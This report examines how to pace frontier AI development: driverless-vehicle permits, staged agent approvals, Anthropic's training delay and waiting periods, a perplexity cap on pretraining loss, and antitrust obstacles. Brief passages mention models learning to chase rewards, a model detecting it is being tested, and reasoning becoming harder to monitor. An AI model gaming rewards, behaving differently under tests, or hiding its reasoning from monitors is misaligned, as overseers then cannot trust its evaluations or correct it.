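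California's rules for driverless heavy trucks took between eight and thirteen years, depending on the starting date, according to the trade site Carrier Atlas. Until April, the state did not allow these trucks at all. The ban protected California's roads, but it led companies to develop the trucks in Texas and other states.

Oversight in California seems to have kept up well enough to catch one bad operator, but the staff did not grow to match the traffic. The permits helped by keeping the number of operators small. In 2025, about 30 companies could test with a safety driver, and only three had permits for public use.

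### What cars have that agents lack

Thousands of companies can build an agent on a rented model, and no agency has a list of them. A driverless car carries a number plate, operates in one place at a time and takes months to manufacture, while a software firm can add copies of its agent as fast as it can rent computers. The state also controls the roads, which gives it an obvious place to require a permit. People nearby usually notice a car crash, but a hiring agent may turn away good applicants for months before anyone notices.

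Staging could still work where someone controls access to something an agent needs, such as a payment network, hospital records or a government service. A bank could start by requiring the user's approval for every payment. After 3,000 payments without an error, it could be fairly confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand, and let the agent make small payments without approval. A popular agent might make 3,000 payments in a day, so the bank could gather evidence much faster than is possible with cars.

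But the evidence goes out of date. If the developer replaces the underlying model, which may happen every few months, the bank may be dealing with a different agent. The bank would have to start again after each major change, or at least repeat a sample of the tests. It would also learn little about rare attacks from the 3,000 payments, since an attacker can wait until the limits come off.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

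No American law requires frontier models to pass through such stages, though the MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The government has intervened informally. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Otherwise, companies decide how fast to deploy.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Dario Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh.

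In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks companies should slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Anthropic has taken two steps that other companies could copy.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No security incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei, the company's CEO, wants a law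 that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The waiting period is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the training run can then use whatever the researchers have learned.

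The waiting periods have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how long they would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
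|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

A simple calculation shows why one wait costs so little. During the wait, researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make them work s times as fast, a wait of w days costs them

w × (1 − 1/s)

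days of work at the new speed. With a model that makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait costs about 1.3 days. With one that doubles the speed of research, it costs seven. The forecasts are higher because a late model also makes its successors late, and because the group expects models to speed up research more and more. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the wait to every model for years.

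Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had spoken of gaining "an extra year or two", which these measures would not provide. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher and wants the companies to stop. He supposes that reaching a critical level might take six more generations of Claude, in which case a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days.

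What overseers can do during each wait matters just as much. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, so 14 days is enough for a test of that kind. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit only in the longer wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. A short wait could still be useful if evaluators had their tests ready and got access on the first day.

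### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that frontier companies agree on a shared cap on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

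Such a cap needs a unit of measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which is another way of expressing the pretraining loss described earlier:

perplexity = e^loss

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code, which gives a perplexity of about 2.14, where 1 would be perfect prediction. On average, its uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 2.14 equally likely tokens.

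Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which ones. He proposes that developers agree on a loss limit and a milestone, and keep their models' loss above the limit until they reach the milestone. The milestone could be, for example, a new monitoring method to replace today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

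Companies would have to agree quickly. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At the rate of 0.156 a year that METR calculated for recent models, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the rate that held before February 2026, reaching those levels would have taken between one and a half and two and a half years.

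Perplexity is useful for setting a limit because it sums up broad ability in one number, it does not max out as benchmarks do, and a company can measure it before the model goes through reinforcement learning. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises three objections to using it this way.

His first objection is the mismatch between loss and capability that GPT-4o and o3 showed earlier. Adding o1 and GPT-4.5 to the comparison shows how a limit could go wrong:

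| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that loss is easy to manipulate because customers never see it. A company could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing how it ends the training run, but to make a finished product look less capable it would have to lose sales or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability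 to any text containing a Z. Since −log 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe. Companies would probably put more reinforcement learning into smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic reports that among four Claude models that went through later training together, the larger ones misbehaved less in automated tests (the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better). This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes, because the largest model was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. On the other side, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder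 to monitor.

Loss is also hard to compare across companies because it is an average per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If a word carries 1.2 units of surprise in total, a model that splits it into two tokens averages 0.6 per token, and one that splits it into three averages 0.4. A third party could probably fix this by giving every company the same text and calculating the loss per character.

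Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. He would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with embedded evaluators to check the figures. Together these describe what matters better than a single number would, but they give companies more to dispute. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections and still think a perplexity limit would do some good if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki does not say who that would be.

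The computing power used in training may be a worse yardstick than either. Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is the threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Since June, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower it to 10^25.

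### Rivals, internal models and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A few delays of that length would use up the whole lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and so probably an agreement with China. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far less than a shared limit on AI progress.

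Holding back a product also does not restrict models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its capability index in November, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. 机器之心 notes that this gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic's 14-day wait is aimed at internal use, so it matters more than its length suggests. But it covers only research on capabilities, and Anthropic itself decides which models "advance the frontier". Outsiders cannot easily check whether it keeps the promise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how companies allocate their computing power, which would help, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of that allocation.

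Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a good motive is not always a defence. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A judge could view an agreement to hold back better AI models in a similar way, even though it would delay something dangerous, while the carmakers were accused of delaying a remedy.

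On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regard the companies' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. The claim looks difficult to prove, because companies may say the same thing in public, or copy one another, without agreeing to. But the case can discourage cooperation even if it fails, since lawyers may tell executives to stop discussing pace with their rivals.

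Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, though the answer would not bind private plaintiffs. Slowing down alone, as Anthropic did, carries the least legal risk but puts a company at the greatest competitive disadvantage. A law that set the same limit for every company would remove both the legal risk and the disadvantage.

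### Whether delay costs more than it saves

Driverless cars provide the clearest argument against waiting. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. If that is even roughly right, each year of delay leads to serious injuries that the cars would have prevented. Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), modelled the choice and found that releasing cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Delaying capable AI agents would also do harm, for example by slowing medical research and leaving software flaws unfixed.

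The argument holds for cars because crashes are frequent enough to count and each one harms only a few people. Regulators can see within months whether they were wrong and, if so, reverse course, as the DMV did with Cruise. The argument also holds for many ordinary agents, which is a good reason not to delay a travel-booking agent until every possible oversight body exists. It is much weaker for a model that could break into thousands of networks in a week, because the harm would be done before anyone could count it.

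A subtler objection is that a limit may only store up progress. If companies stop training stronger models for six months but keep discovering better methods, they can use all those discoveries at once when the limit ends, and overseers face a sudden jump instead of a steady rise. Someone could also steal the unused methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods as well. They also argue that the delay is harmful overall only if the later rush does more damage than the extra time prevents.

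Which effect is larger depends on whether overseers finish something during the delay. Britain's institute took five months to build its last test range. If the next one also took five months, and a model that needed it was four months away, a two-month pause would let the institute finish the range a month before the model arrived. But if the company then used its stored-up methods to regain more than a month, the model would still arrive before the range was ready. Lifting the limit in steps would be safer, with each step waiting until a particular piece of oversight, such as the new range, was finished.
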